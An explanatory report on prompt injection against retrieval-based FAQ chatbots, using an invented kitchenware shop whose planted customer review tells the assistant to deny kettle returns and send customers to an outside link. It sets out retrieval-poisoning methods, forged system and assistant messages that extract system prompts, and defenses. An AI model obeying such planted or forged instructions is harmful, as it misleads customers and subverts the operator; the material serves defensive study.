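# Injected content in the context window of simple FAQ chatbots: risks and controls

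## How an FAQ chatbot works and what its context window holds

An FAQ chatbot is a program that answers common questions using a fixed set of documents or approved replies. Shops, universities and public offices use such chatbots on their websites for questions about refunds, opening hours or lost passwords. Older ones match words in the question to a stored reply. Many newer ones pass the question to a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text continues. The model receives the question together with the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far and passages from the operator's documents. This combined text is the context window, and anyone who can add words to it may change the answer, which security specialists call prompt injection.

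Most research on prompt injection deals with more ambitious systems than FAQ chatbots, such as coding agents and personal copilots. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examines customer-service chatbots that small businesses add to their websites with third-party plugins, which are ready-made components that connect a site to a commercial language model. The study found 17 such plugins on 10,417 websites in a web crawl from August 2024, and on 17,474 in one from April 2025. In a spot check of 200 sites from the first crawl, 125 had a chatbot that answered.

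The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the security risks of applications built on language models. Prompt injection came first for the third year running in the latest edition, published in August (OWASP, 2026). It would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP attributes the low count to security teams working hard against injection, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few people attempted attacks, and the public record is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

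### Four designs, and how far "reflex" describes them

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, describes the simple reflex agent as the simplest kind of agent. It selects an action based on its current input and ignores everything that came before. Its behavior comes from condition-action rules, such as the chapter's example of a rule for an automated taxi, "if the car in front is braking, then initiate braking". The agent's program turns the raw input into a description of the current situation, finds the first rule whose condition matches that description, and returns the rule's action.

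Such an agent works only if the current input contains everything needed for the right decision. Russell and Norvig note that the braking rule can fail behind an older car, because a single video frame does not always show whether the red lights are brake lights or tail lights. The taxi then brakes continually or never. Their remedy is an agent with internal state, which stores the previous frame and compares it with the current one. An FAQ chatbot that sees only the current message has the same problem with follow-up questions such as "And if I've opened the box?", which depend on earlier messages for their meaning.

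Suppose a shop wants an assistant for questions about returns. It could build one in four ways.

A chatbot that uses keyword rules might display the returns policy if a message contains "return" or "refund". This design almost exactly matches the textbook definition of a simple reflex agent. Red Hat, a software company, gives a similar example of such an agent, an email auto-responder that sends a canned reply when it finds certain keywords.

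Some FAQ chatbots pick a canned answer with a classifier, a statistical model that sorts inputs into categories. The shop trains it on past questions, each labeled with the approved answer that fits, and the program displays the answer whose category scores highest for a new question. Nobody writes the conditions by hand, but Russell and Norvig say that an agent can learn its condition-action connections and that talk of "rules" and "matching" is purely conceptual. The chatbot is still a simple reflex agent because, once training stops, it gives the same answer to the same question.

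An FAQ chatbot can use a language model to pick an answer from a fixed list. The operator lists the permitted answers, asks the model to return only the label of the best one, and checks the result with ordinary code. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on Claude models, gives an example with a three-option quiz question. The developer instructs the model to return only the letter, and the code raises an error if the reply isn't A, B or C.

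An FAQ chatbot can use a language model to write answers from retrieved text. The program searches the knowledge base (the shop's documents) for passages relevant to the question and places them in the context window, where the model uses them to write an answer. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

The two language-model designs are only loosely "reflexes". *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares language models with production systems, which are older programs made of condition-action rules for rewriting text. Such a rule turns a text X into X followed by some continuation Y. A language model also extends X, but it assigns a probability P(Y | X) to every possible continuation and draws one. Unlike the discrete, readable rules of a production system, a language model's billions of parameters can't be read as rules,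 and the model's output can vary from one run to the next.

If the model only picks answers from a list, its actions are as fixed as the keyword program's, but no one can look up the condition under which it will choose a given answer. If it writes the reply itself, the operator has fixed neither the conditions nor the actions. The model still resembles a reflex agent only in that it reacts to the text it is given and keeps nothing afterwards.

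### The context window as working memory

Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. The guide calls the window a "working memory", as distinct from the much larger body of text on which the company trained the model. Its size is measured in tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes one at a time. Anthropic gives limits between 200,000 and 1 million tokens for the models it lists. A returns policy fills a tiny part of that, and a small shop could often paste in its entire help section. However, the guide also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, which is one reason to retrieve a few relevant passages instead.

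Sumers and colleagues also describe the context as a form of working memory, but they use the term more broadly, for a data structure that persists across calls to the model. The surrounding program fills a template from working memory, sends the result to the model, parses the output and stores it back in working memory. They define retrieval as reading from long-term memory into working memory. An FAQ chatbot fits this scheme with little adjustment. Its long-term memory is the knowledge base, which the assistant can read but not write to, and the website's software fills the template and stores the output.

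For each reply, then, the software assembles the context from four parts:

context = system prompt + history + retrieved text + question

The plus sign means joining pieces of text end to end, usually with labels in between. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions and stays the same throughout. The history holds every earlier question and answer in the conversation, so at the visitor's third question it contains two of each, and it grows with every turn. The software looks up the retrieved text to suit the question. The order of the parts varies between products, and some assistants leave out the history or the retrieval. In the notation above, X is this whole assembled text, and the model draws its reply from

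P(reply | system prompt + history + retrieved text + question)

Each part of the context window has a different author. The operator writes the system prompt, and the visitor types the question. The history mixes the visitor's words with the model's earlier output. The retrieved text comes from whoever could write to the documents, which may include people the operator has never dealt with. Labels called message roles mark each piece of text as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool, but the reply still depends on all of the text at once.

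### Three meanings of "stateless"

Lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, describe simple reflex agents as "stateless devices with no memory of past world states". Chatbot developers use "stateless" for three separate properties, and an assistant can have one without the others.

A visitor would notice that a simple FAQ chatbot has no memory across sessions. Each new chat starts with an empty history, even for a customer who comes back the next day. Within one chat, the chatbot may follow the conversation perfectly well.

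The model is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing between calls. In its developer documentation, OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic by default has developers send the full conversation with every request. An assistant can seem to remember the kettle that a customer mentioned two messages ago because the software has sent those messages to the model again. Russell and Norvig remark that an agent whose actions depend on its past inputs has to remember them, and here the software around the model stores them.

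"Stateless" can also describe a server that keeps no record of the conversation. The history must still be kept somewhere between messages, and Kaya and colleagues found several arrangements among the 17 plugins they studied. Three plugins kept it through an open connection between browser and server. The other 14 used ordinary web requests, each of which stands alone, so their makers had to store the conversation on the website's or plugin company's own servers, with the language model's provider, or in the visitor's browser, which then sends some or all of it back with each new message. The eight plugins that used the browser don't need a conversation record on their servers, but a visitor can forge the history before sending it back.

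Even if a product page calls an assistant "stateless" because it has no memory across sessions, the model provider may still keep text from its conversations. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, and that limit does not apply to conversations that a developer stores through its Conversations API. Anthropic has a test feature that stores a conversation for the developer and deletes it within an hour of its last use. The assistant will not recognize a returning visitor from these records unless the operator's software first retrieves the old conversation.

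### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the person using the assistant sends instructions meant to override the operator's. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* also includes cases where a visitor triggers unintended behavior by accident. In a typical case, a visitor gets a shop's FAQ chatbot to write program code or reveal its system prompt. The attacker sees the result on their own screen, and the attack mainly harms the operator.

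In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that the assistant will later read while serving an innocent user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the user. The paper's central observation is that an application that retrieves text blurs the line between data and instructions, because the model may act on words from people with no access to the application as if the operator had written them.

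Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, on code-completion tools and on their own test applications. Bing Chat had a sidebar in the Edge browser that could read whatever page the user had open, and instructions on that page took effect even when the user could not see them. Greshake and colleagues also mention the case closest to an FAQ chatbot, in which an attacker gets text into the documentation files that a system searches. Their worked examples show that the attack was possible in early 2023, but they do not report how often it succeeded.

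Many of the consequences the paper lists require abilities that a simple FAQ chatbot lacks. A chatbot that cannot send email cannot spread an injection by email, and if it has no memory across sessions, an attacker can only store instructions for later visits in the documents. The remaining risks are mostly malicious links and what the paper calls manipulated content, which includes wrong summaries, suppressed sources and disguised advertisements. These are less dramatic than data theft, but they reach people who asked an ordinary question and have good reason to trust the reply.

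Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get past the model provider's safeguards. Kaya and colleagues distinguish the two by the parties involved. Jailbreaking involves the provider and an untrusted user. Prompt injection also involves the application's developer, whose intentions the attacker subverts, and the untrusted party may be either the user or an outside data source. The injected instruction can look harmless because the damage depends on the application. For example, an ordinary sentence about refund deadlines could cost a customer money if it were injected into a returns assistant.

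### No boundary between instructions and data

Prompt injection is similar to SQL injection, in which a website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's input into a template, and an attacker types something that the database executes as part of the command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. Many security professionals make this comparison and believe prompt injection is a new version of a solved problem.

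His argument rests on how databases and language models process input. A database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in queries. Because instructions and data differ in kind, engineers can enforce the separation. With a parameterized query, the developer fixes the command in advance and supplies the visitor's input separately as a value, which the engine never interprets as a command, whatever it contains. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. The formula for its reply has no separate term for the operator's words and no marker that would bar retrieved text from acting as an instruction, and even the role labels enter the model as tokens.

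David C accepts that developers can make attacks harder. They can train a model to prioritize instructions over text in the data that looks like an instruction, mark the data as data, or try to detect injection attempts. In his view, all of these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. He thinks it "very possible" that no one will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way parameterized queries mitigate SQL injection.

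He suggests another comparison, the confused deputy, which is a component that someone with fewer privileges manipulates into acting on their behalf. Engineers can fix the classic kind, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so the operator has to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack and accept some remaining risk. If a system cannot tolerate that risk, he adds, a language model may be the wrong tool.

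An FAQ chatbot is a privileged deputy because it speaks to customers in the shop's name, even though it cannot issue a refund or open a customer's account. A stranger who could never edit the returns page can speak with that authority through the assistant. The NCSC post quotes a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Taken strictly, this rule means that an assistant that has just read a customer review should have no more authority to state the shop's policy than the reviewer has, and few operators would want such an assistant.

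No one can guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions, but this does not mean that it will obey all of them. Kaya and colleagues found that commercial models resisted injected instructions considerably better when a plugin kept the role labels intact. Training has evidently made these models more likely to follow the operator's instructions, but this tendency varies with the input, whereas a parameterized query separates data from commands for every input. OWASP reaches much the same practical conclusion as the NCSC. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's 2026 list advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach.

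### A returns assistant and a hostile review

The returns assistant of an invented online kitchenware shop can show how these pieces work together. The shop's situation is common enough. Of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined, 15 offered tools, such as automatic copying of web pages, that do not separate the site's own text from third-party text. In a manual check of randomly selected e-commerce sites, about 13% had already exposed their chatbots to third-party content such as customer reviews. That figure is the share of sites where an outsider could plant text, not the share that had been attacked.

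The shop has chosen the fourth design, in which a language model writes the answer from retrieved text. The assistant can use earlier messages from the same session but has no memory across sessions. It has no tools, so it can't look up an order or pay anyone. The knowledge base holds the returns policy, a page on delivery, and the product pages, which the plugin copied in full. One of those product pages contains a description of a kettle, followed by customer reviews.

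One review starts with a complaint about the lid, then gives instructions to any automated assistant that reads the page. The assistant is to tell customers that the shop does not take kettles back and send them to an outside web address for compensation. The reviewer only needed to be able to post a review. They have never seen the system prompt and never talk to the assistant.

Some days later a customer asks about delivery times, gets a correct answer, and then asks whether she can return the kettle now that she has opened the box. The search finds the relevant passage of the returns policy, but also the review, which mentions both kettles and returns.

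| Part of the context | Content in the example | Author |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Answer only questions about orders and returns, using the passages supplied | The shop |
| History | The question about delivery times and the reply to it | The customer and the model |
| Retrieved text, first passage | Customers may return opened goods within 30 days | The shop |
| Retrieved text, second passage | The complaint about the lid and the sentences addressed to the assistant | The hostile reviewer |
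| Question | Whether she can return the opened kettle | The customer |

The model receives all five rows as one sequence of tokens and continues it. It may follow the policy passage and tell the customer that she has 30 days, or it may follow the review and give her a refusal and the reviewer's link. The refusal and link would appear in the shop's own chat window, with nothing on her screen to show that a reviewer supplied them.

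## How outside text enters the knowledge base and gets retrieved

The plugin copied the hostile review into the knowledge base along with the product page, a step developers call ingestion. Days later, the search placed the review in the context window of the customer's chat. An operator can intervene at either step.

### From web page to context window

Text often enters the knowledge base through a scraper, a program that visits a site's pages and copies their text. The plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied also accept uploaded documents and pasted text, but scraping takes the least work. Many plugins scrape again on a schedule, so a new delivery price reaches the chatbot automatically. When the researchers tested the scrapers on real pages, most removed the HTML, the markup that gives a page its structure, and kept all the visible text.

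The program then cuts the text into chunks, passages short enough that several fit into the context window at once. Kaya and colleagues built a test chatbot from 35 product pages of a water-bottle shop, using 600-token chunks that each overlap the next by 300 tokens. With these settings, any text of up to 300 tokens, such as a 200-word review, fits whole into at least one chunk, usually along with the text next to it on the page.

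An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar vectors. When a visitor asks a question, the same model turns the question into a vector too. The program scores every chunk by its cosine similarity to the question:

sim(q, D) = E(q) · E(D) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(D)‖)

Here q is the question, D is a chunk and E converts either one into a vector. The score runs from −1 to 1, and the program keeps the few chunks with the highest scores, often five. The score depends only on the wording of the question and the chunk, so a customer's sentence about returning kettles is scored the same way as one written by the shop.

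Finally, the program inserts the selected chunks into the context window, under a message role that varies by plugin. Some plugins skip the search and copy a whole document into the context, and some can copy whatever page the visitor has open. One of the 17 plugins instead fine-tunes the model, continuing its training on the scraped text.

### Where the author's name drops out

On the kettle page, the review sits in its own box with a name, a date and some stars, so a reader can tell it from the product description. In the HTML, tags mark the edges of that box. Once the scraper has stripped them, the name and date may survive as loose words, but nothing shows where the customer's text ends and the shop's resumes. Chunking can then put text from both in one passage, and a single vector represents the whole passage.

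Other kinds of document lose the information about who wrote what at different points. Help-desk software typically stores a customer's message and the employee's reply as separate entries, each with a sender, but the senders are lost if someone exports old tickets as plain text to give the chatbot a stock of solved problems. A wiki records who wrote which sentence only in its revision history, so a scraper that copies only the article doesn't collect that information.

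Losing the page structure may also make the model more likely to follow injected instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) took 100 distinct injections from live web pages and tested 13 models on summarizing the pages that contained them. The models followed the injected text in 3.9% of runs when given the page as plain text and in 1.1% when given the HTML. A fifth of the HTML runs failed, mostly because the input was too long, which accounts for some of the gap. Excluding those runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, so the plain-text rate is still nearly three times as high.

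The researchers attribute this to the markup, which reveals that many of these injections sit in hidden parts of the page. An injection in a visible review lacks that clue, so keeping the HTML might help a shop less than these figures suggest, unless the model also learns to treat anything inside a review container as untrusted.

### Why planted text outlasts the session

Every chat searches the same knowledge base, even if the chatbot keeps no memory between sessions. Once a planted review is copied into the knowledge base, it can affect anyone whose question retrieves it for as long as the copy exists, while someone who manipulates only their own conversation affects one chat. After the review is deleted from the product page, the copy remains at least until the next scrape, and longer if the scraper adds new pages without removing old text.

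Khodayari and colleagues provide some evidence on how long injections stay on web pages. They took pages that contained an injection in October 2025 and looked up older copies in the Internet Archive. An injection was already present in 93% of the copies from three months earlier and 66% of those from a year earlier. These figures overstate how long a typical injection lasts, because the sample leaves out pages whose injections were removed before October. When the researchers reloaded the pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections they had found in ordinary page elements were gone.

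### From one planted text to misled customers

The harm from a planted text depends on three quantities:

users affected = queries × share that retrieve the text × share of those in which the model obeys it

The table applies this to the kitchenware shop. All its numbers are invented.

| Setup | Questions a month | Share that retrieve the review | Share of those in which the model obeys | Customers misled a month |
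|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over all scraped pages | 2,000 | 3% | 10% | 6 |
| Same search, more resistant model | 2,000 | 3% | 1% | 0.6 |
| All product pages copied into every context | 2,000 | 100% | 10% | 200 |
| Reviews kept out of the knowledge base | 2,000 | 0% | n/a | 0 |

The single review would mislead only six customers a month, but that would add up to 36 if nobody noticed for half a year, and each might have lost the price of a kettle. With the more resistant model, the shop would mislead one customer about every seven weeks, rarely enough that staff could take the complaint for a misunderstanding.

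The formula counts answers rather than customers, so a customer who asks twice may count twice. It also shows why a published attack success rate can't be read as the risk to visitors. Many experiments place the malicious text directly in the context window, which sets the retrieval share to 100%. They measure how often the model follows the text but don't test whether a real search would have retrieved it.

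### How many shops expose their chatbots

Kaya and colleagues took seven of their 17 plugins from the WordPress plugin marketplace, after removing unsuitable search results, and found the other ten, all commercial, through search engines and comparison articles. They then found the 10,417 websites by searching for traces of these plugins in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They left out larger customer-service products such as Zendesk and Intercom, so their results describe mainly small businesses, although the websites also include those of local governments, universities and international airports.

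The scrapers of 15 plugins copy third-party text. To check how often this happens in practice, the researchers picked 100 e-commerce sites at random from those with a working chatbot built on the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked each of the 36 chatbots why a particular customer had complained about a product. Thirteen answered with details from the review.

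This method shows exposure without planting anything on a real site. It probably misses some cases, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss individual customers. The researchers also looked only at product reviews, while outside text can enter through guest posts, social media feeds, community wikis and support threads. All 100 shops in the sample used the same plugin, and with a sample that size, the true share among comparable shops could plausibly lie anywhere between 8% and 21%.

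### Getting the text retrieved

Early research on knowledge base attacks focused on making the model give false answers rather than follow injected instructions. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) described an attacker who picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds a few texts written so that the search finds them and the model repeats the answer. The attack succeeded 90% of the time with five such texts per question in a knowledge base of millions of texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presented a version that needs only one planted text per question.

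Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, distinguish poisoning, which changes the answer to a question, from injection, which changes the task. Planted text has to be about the same subject as the question to poison the answer, but an injection can be about anything. The kettle review does both, since it contains a false statement about returns and an instruction to send customers elsewhere.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a search would find an off-topic instruction in 11 public collections, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. The test used 100 ordinary questions per collection and added one malicious text for each question, telling the model to ignore everything else and answer "Yes". Without further preparation, the malicious text never appeared among the top five results in any collection.

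The researchers then put a short string of words in front of the malicious text. Their program tries thousands of random strings, keeps those that bring the text's vector closest to the question's, and generates new strings that resemble the best ones. After at most 30 rounds, a string of five to ten tokens brought the malicious text into the top five results almost every time in seven of the collections. In the two hardest collections, success rates mostly exceeded 80% with strings of about 15 tokens. The only access the attacker needs is the ability to add one text to the knowledge base, and the computation costs as little as $0.21 per question.

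The attack's success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the question, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. In a medical collection where the attack never failed, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of about 0.64. In a large collection of web passages, the figure was 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. For an FAQ chatbot, this suggests that questions the shop has never properly answered are the easiest to attack. A few clear pages on returning kettles would compete with the hostile review for retrieval, although Chang and colleagues did not test a knowledge base as small as a shop's.

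The attacker also has to guess which embedding model the site uses. Strings built for a small open model worked on OpenAI's model only 10% of the time, while strings built for OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested.

A hostile reviewer may not need any of this preparation, because a review of a kettle is already about the kettle. The malicious text in Chang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, was a separate document unrelated to the question. If chunking has joined the review to the shop's own description, a question that matches the description will also retrieve the review. In the water-bottle test, Kaya and colleagues only put the product's name in front of the instruction, and the retrieved chunk contained both the malicious comment and harmless text from the page. The finding that unprepared text is never retrieved should therefore not reassure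 a shop that scrapes its reviews much.

### Injections on the live web

Khodayari and colleagues also measured how often people plant such text. They searched for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as commands to ignore previous instructions, across 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites) in Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot. They then checked the matches, partly by hand, to exclude tutorials and news stories about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches using two other services brought the total to 15,387.

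Most of these have little to do with FAQ chatbots. Site operators placed 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample, often to confuse or turn away programs that copy their content. More than half of those were in server headers, which a text scraper never reads. Another 18% came from outside contributors to platforms, for instance in job postings. Visitors' comments and similar posts accounted for 220 injections on 81 hosts, or about one host in 300,000. The closest match to the kettle review is a group of 1,262 injections meant to make the model send users to a different website, but all of them were on a single host.

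The count is a lower bound. It covers only explicit phrases, so it would miss a review stating that the shop never takes kettles back. It also mostly misses languages other than English and leaves out pages behind a login, where many support threads are. The number may have grown since then. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Even so, explicit injections in comments are very rare, while outsiders' text reaches the chatbot at perhaps one shop in eight. Nobody has measured how often shops' reviews contain subtler injections.

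Estimates of how often models obey injected instructions vary even more widely. In the summarization test, the models followed the web's actual injections in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Chang and colleagues found that a single retrieved document made most of the 11 open models they tested answer "Yes" almost every time. The difference probably comes from both the injected text and the task. Chang and colleagues wrote their instruction to take over question answering, while many injections on the web ask for things like random numbers and compete with a request to summarize the page. Kaya and colleagues' test is closer to a shop's situation, and even its safer configurations failed in roughly 5–10% of attempts. But that attack misused a web search tool, which the returns assistant doesn't have. An operator who wants a figure for the last factor in the formula would have to test their own assistant.

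### Controlling what enters the knowledge base

The most reliable way to keep outsiders' text out is for the shop to switch off the scraper and upload only documents that its staff wrote. The chatbot then can't use information from product pages, and someone must upload a new version whenever a policy changes. If they forget, the chatbot will give customers outdated information, such as last year's refund deadline. Limiting the scraper to a list of approved pages keeps the text current but still lets in reviews, because they are on the same pages as the product descriptions.

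Kaya and colleagues built UGCBuster, a tool that finds the user-written parts of a page. It groups the page's text by its position in the HTML and uses a language model to look for signs of user content, such as usernames, timestamps or question-and-answer threads. It then marks the largest container that holds only such content, so that the scraper can skip it. In a test on three pages from each of ten shop sites, the tool found the right containers every time and made one false detection. Scanning cost about $0.05 per page, or around $20 for a 400-page shop site.

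UGCBuster was tested on only thirty pages, none of which contained reviews written to fool it. It uses a language model to read the reviews, so a review could in principle target that model as well as the chatbot. Excluding reviews may also remove the only answers to some customer questions, such as whether a kettle is noisy or its lid comes loose.

Provenance records can preserve some of that information. The program stores each chunk with its source page, its date, and whether staff or outsiders wrote it, and never combines text by different authors in one chunk. The search can then use reviews for questions about noise and ignore them for questions about refunds. The scraper has to identify who wrote the text before it strips the HTML, which the plugins in the study don't do. The operator also has to decide which questions can be answered using outsiders' text, and some questions, such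 as "Can I return it if the lid is loose?", concern both the product and the refund policy. Neither Kaya and colleagues nor Phan and colleagues measured how much such records reduce attacks.

A shop can also have someone review new text before it enters the knowledge base. The reviewer should read the extracted text rather than the web page, because people who plant instructions usually hide them. Khodayari and colleagues found that only about 5% of the injections in ordinary page elements were visible when they loaded the pages in a browser. The rest were hidden with tricks such as white text on a white background, or were no longer on the page. Review delays updates, but a shop can limit the delay by adding staff edits immediately and reviewing only what outsiders wrote. Software that scans passages for instructions can also shorten the queue. A reviewer will spot a command addressed to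 an AI more easily than a plausible false statement about kettles.

So far, the plugin makers have not adopted these ideas. Kaya and colleagues reported the indirect injection risk to the developers of two of the plugins, including the most popular one, and neither took steps to reduce it.

### Controlling what the search passes on

If outsiders' text stays in the knowledge base, the program can still filter it after retrieval. Phan and colleagues' MINE tries to keep the sentences that best answer the question, without looking for attacks at all. It splits the retrieved text into pieces of a sentence or so and searches for a set C of pieces with a high score:

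score(C) = −½ log(1 − sim(q, C)²) − α · Var(C)

The first term rises as the average vector of the set gets closer to the question's vector. Var(C) measures how far the pieces lie from that average, so the second term penalizes a set whose pieces cover different subjects. The constant α, which Phan and colleagues set to 0.4, controls the size of the penalty. Trying every set would take too long, so the program gives each piece a weight, adjusts the weights over 20 steps to raise the score, and keeps the pieces with the highest weights. An instruction to write a shoe advertisement, inserted into an article about architecture, scores badly on both terms.

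Phan and colleagues tested this on 694 questions, each with a short text containing the answer and an injection. Averaged over five styles of attack, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 followed the injection 70% of the time without a defense and answered the question correctly 39% of the time. With MINE, it followed the injection 0.55% of the time and answered 92% of the questions correctly. On texts without injections, MINE lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 92.2%. When only the pieces most similar to the question were kept, without the penalty for spread, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time.

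An attacker who knows how the filter works does better. Phan and colleagues wrote injections that matched the topic of the text and placed one near each end of it. These succeeded 4.8% of the time on short texts and 23.2% of the time on texts of about 4,000 words. Accuracy on the longer texts also fell to 65%. The passages an FAQ chatbot retrieves are usually closer in length to the short texts, unless the plugin copies in whole pages.

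The kettle review raises a harder problem for MINE. Its claim that the shop doesn't take kettles back is highly relevant to a question about returning a kettle, so a filter that selects for relevance would tend to keep it. The filter is more likely to remove the instruction to visit another website. Strings like those Chang and colleagues build might also help an attacker here, since they raise a text's similarity to the question, but splitting the text could separate the string from the instruction. Chang and colleagues found that with most embedding models the string still worked when they scattered its words through the text. They did not test filters that reorder results, and Phan and colleagues did not test such strings, so it is unclear whether the strings would get an instruction past such a filter.

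MINE also loses some coverage. It kept five pieces from each short text, and a returns policy often has its important exception in a separate sentence. If MINE keeps "Opened goods are returnable" but drops "This excludes water filters", the customer gets a wrong answer from a genuine page. Its way of splitting text also assumes ordinary prose, so it is a poor fit for a table of delivery prices.

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so one planted passage can spoil only one of them. Phan and colleagues point out that such methods need extra model calls for every question. They suit questions that many independent sources answer. In the kettle case, one passage gives the policy, one contradicts it, and the others probably don't mention returns, so there is no majority to rely on. The method would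 also struggle with questions whose answer is spread over two pages. A small FAQ is likely to state each fact once, so it gains less from combining answers than a web search would.

### Logs and clean-up

When a customer complains that the chatbot sent her to a strange website, the shop needs to know which passage caused the reply. But 13 of the 15 plugins that scrape third-party text don't show the retrieved passages in their dashboards. The owner sees only the customer's ordinary question and the strange reply, and could easily blame the model for making things up. For some of these plugins, the retrieved text appears in the model provider's logs, but few shop owners would think to look there.

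A useful log entry contains the question, the reply, and each retrieved passage's identifier and version at the time. The version matters because a customer may later edit or delete a review that the chatbot retrieved. Logging doesn't reduce what the chatbot can answer, but it means the shop stores customers' questions, which can include names and order details, and has to decide how long to keep them.

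To clean up the knowledge base, the shop first has to remove the review from the web page, or the next scheduled scrape will bring it back. The shop then has to delete every chunk that contained the review, usually at least two if chunks overlap, and rebuild those chunks from the cleaned page. It can then ask the original question again to check that the review no longer appears, and search the log for other customers who received an answer based on it.

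Restoring the whole knowledge base from an earlier backup is quicker, but it undoes every legitimate update made since then, and the backup may already contain the review. If a plugin fine-tunes the model on scraped text, there is no passage to delete, so its operator would have to fine-tune the original model again on clean text.

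## Conversation history and caches in assistants that keep no memory

If the kitchenware shop's server doesn't store conversations, the customer's browser has to resend her earlier question about delivery when she asks about the kettle. The server then builds the context window partly from text that a visitor could have changed before sending it.

### How a visitor forges history

In an ordinary request, the browser sends the chatbot's greeting, the visitor's first question, the reply, and the new question, each labeled with a role. A visitor with a little technical skill can edit this list of messages by rewriting something the assistant said, adding a reply it never gave, or inserting a message labeled "system" as if it came from the operator.

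Kaya and colleagues found that eight of the 17 plugins they studied, used by about 8,000 websites, accepted forged messages without any check. Seven of the eight accepted them under both the system and assistant labels, and one accepted only forged assistant messages. The model provider sometimes limits the damage. At the time of the study, Anthropic's and Google's models allowed only one system message, so an extra one usually caused an error, but they still accepted forged assistant messages.

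Model providers train their models to give system messages priority over user messages, but this training doesn't let a model check who attached the label. If a visitor changes the label on an instruction from "user" to "system", the model gives the visitor's words the priority meant for the operator's. Kaya and colleagues point out that the change can be as small as one token, and that it puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for, because attempts to override the operator during training came from the user role. More of the same training would probably not help much, since the model has to follow genuine system messages and a forged one can look identical.

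A forged assistant message probably works for a different reason. The model continues the conversation it receives, so if the assistant appears to have agreed to do something, a refusal would be inconsistent with the earlier messages.

### How often forged history works

Researchers tried to obtain the system prompts of 300 randomly chosen live chatbots, all built on the most popular plugin. Asking directly for the prompt worked on 1% of them, while forged system messages worked on 56% and forged assistant messages on 55%. In total, 219 of the 300 chatbots revealed their prompt.

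The researchers didn't know the real prompts, so they counted an extraction as successful if the reply contained at least three sentences that read like an operator's instructions. A model can make up such sentences, but 76% of the extracted prompts contained most of a known template, so most were probably genuine. The overlap with known templates also means that much of the leaked text was hardly secret.

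The gap between 1% and 56% overstates the effect of the label. The forged messages contained instructions written to overcome a refusal, while the comparison was a plain request. Kaya and colleagues' controlled experiments are more informative because they used essentially the same instructions under each label. They simulated a sales assistant for water bottles with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and ran each combination ten times per model. The attacker wanted the assistant either to reveal its system prompt or to write a short computer program, which is useless to a bottle shop's customers but costs the shop money. (A third goal, misusing the chatbot's tools, doesn't apply to an assistant that has none.)

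The researchers based their system prompts on prompts they found on live sites. The basic prompt described the assistant's job without strict limits. The hardened prompt told the model not to do anything unrelated to its role, and a third version also explicitly banned coding.

| Attacker's goal | System prompt | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
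| Reveal the system prompt | Basic | 54% | 41% | 28% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Hardened | 60% | 38% | 0% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Hardened, coding banned | 60% | 42% | 1% |
| Write a program | Basic | 98% | 59% | 10% |
| Write a program | Hardened | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Write a program | Hardened, coding banned | 24% | 15% | 0% |

The column for system messages covers only the five OpenAI models, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two columns. On those five models, with the hardened prompt, the attacker obtained the system prompt in 60% of runs with a forged system message, 26% with a forged assistant message and none with a user message.

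Hardening the system prompt almost eliminated the attacks from visitors who could only send user messages, but it did nothing to stop forged system messages from revealing the prompt. A shop owner could therefore write careful instructions, test them by typing into the chat window, and conclude that the assistant was safe even though the plugin still let anyone bypass those instructions.

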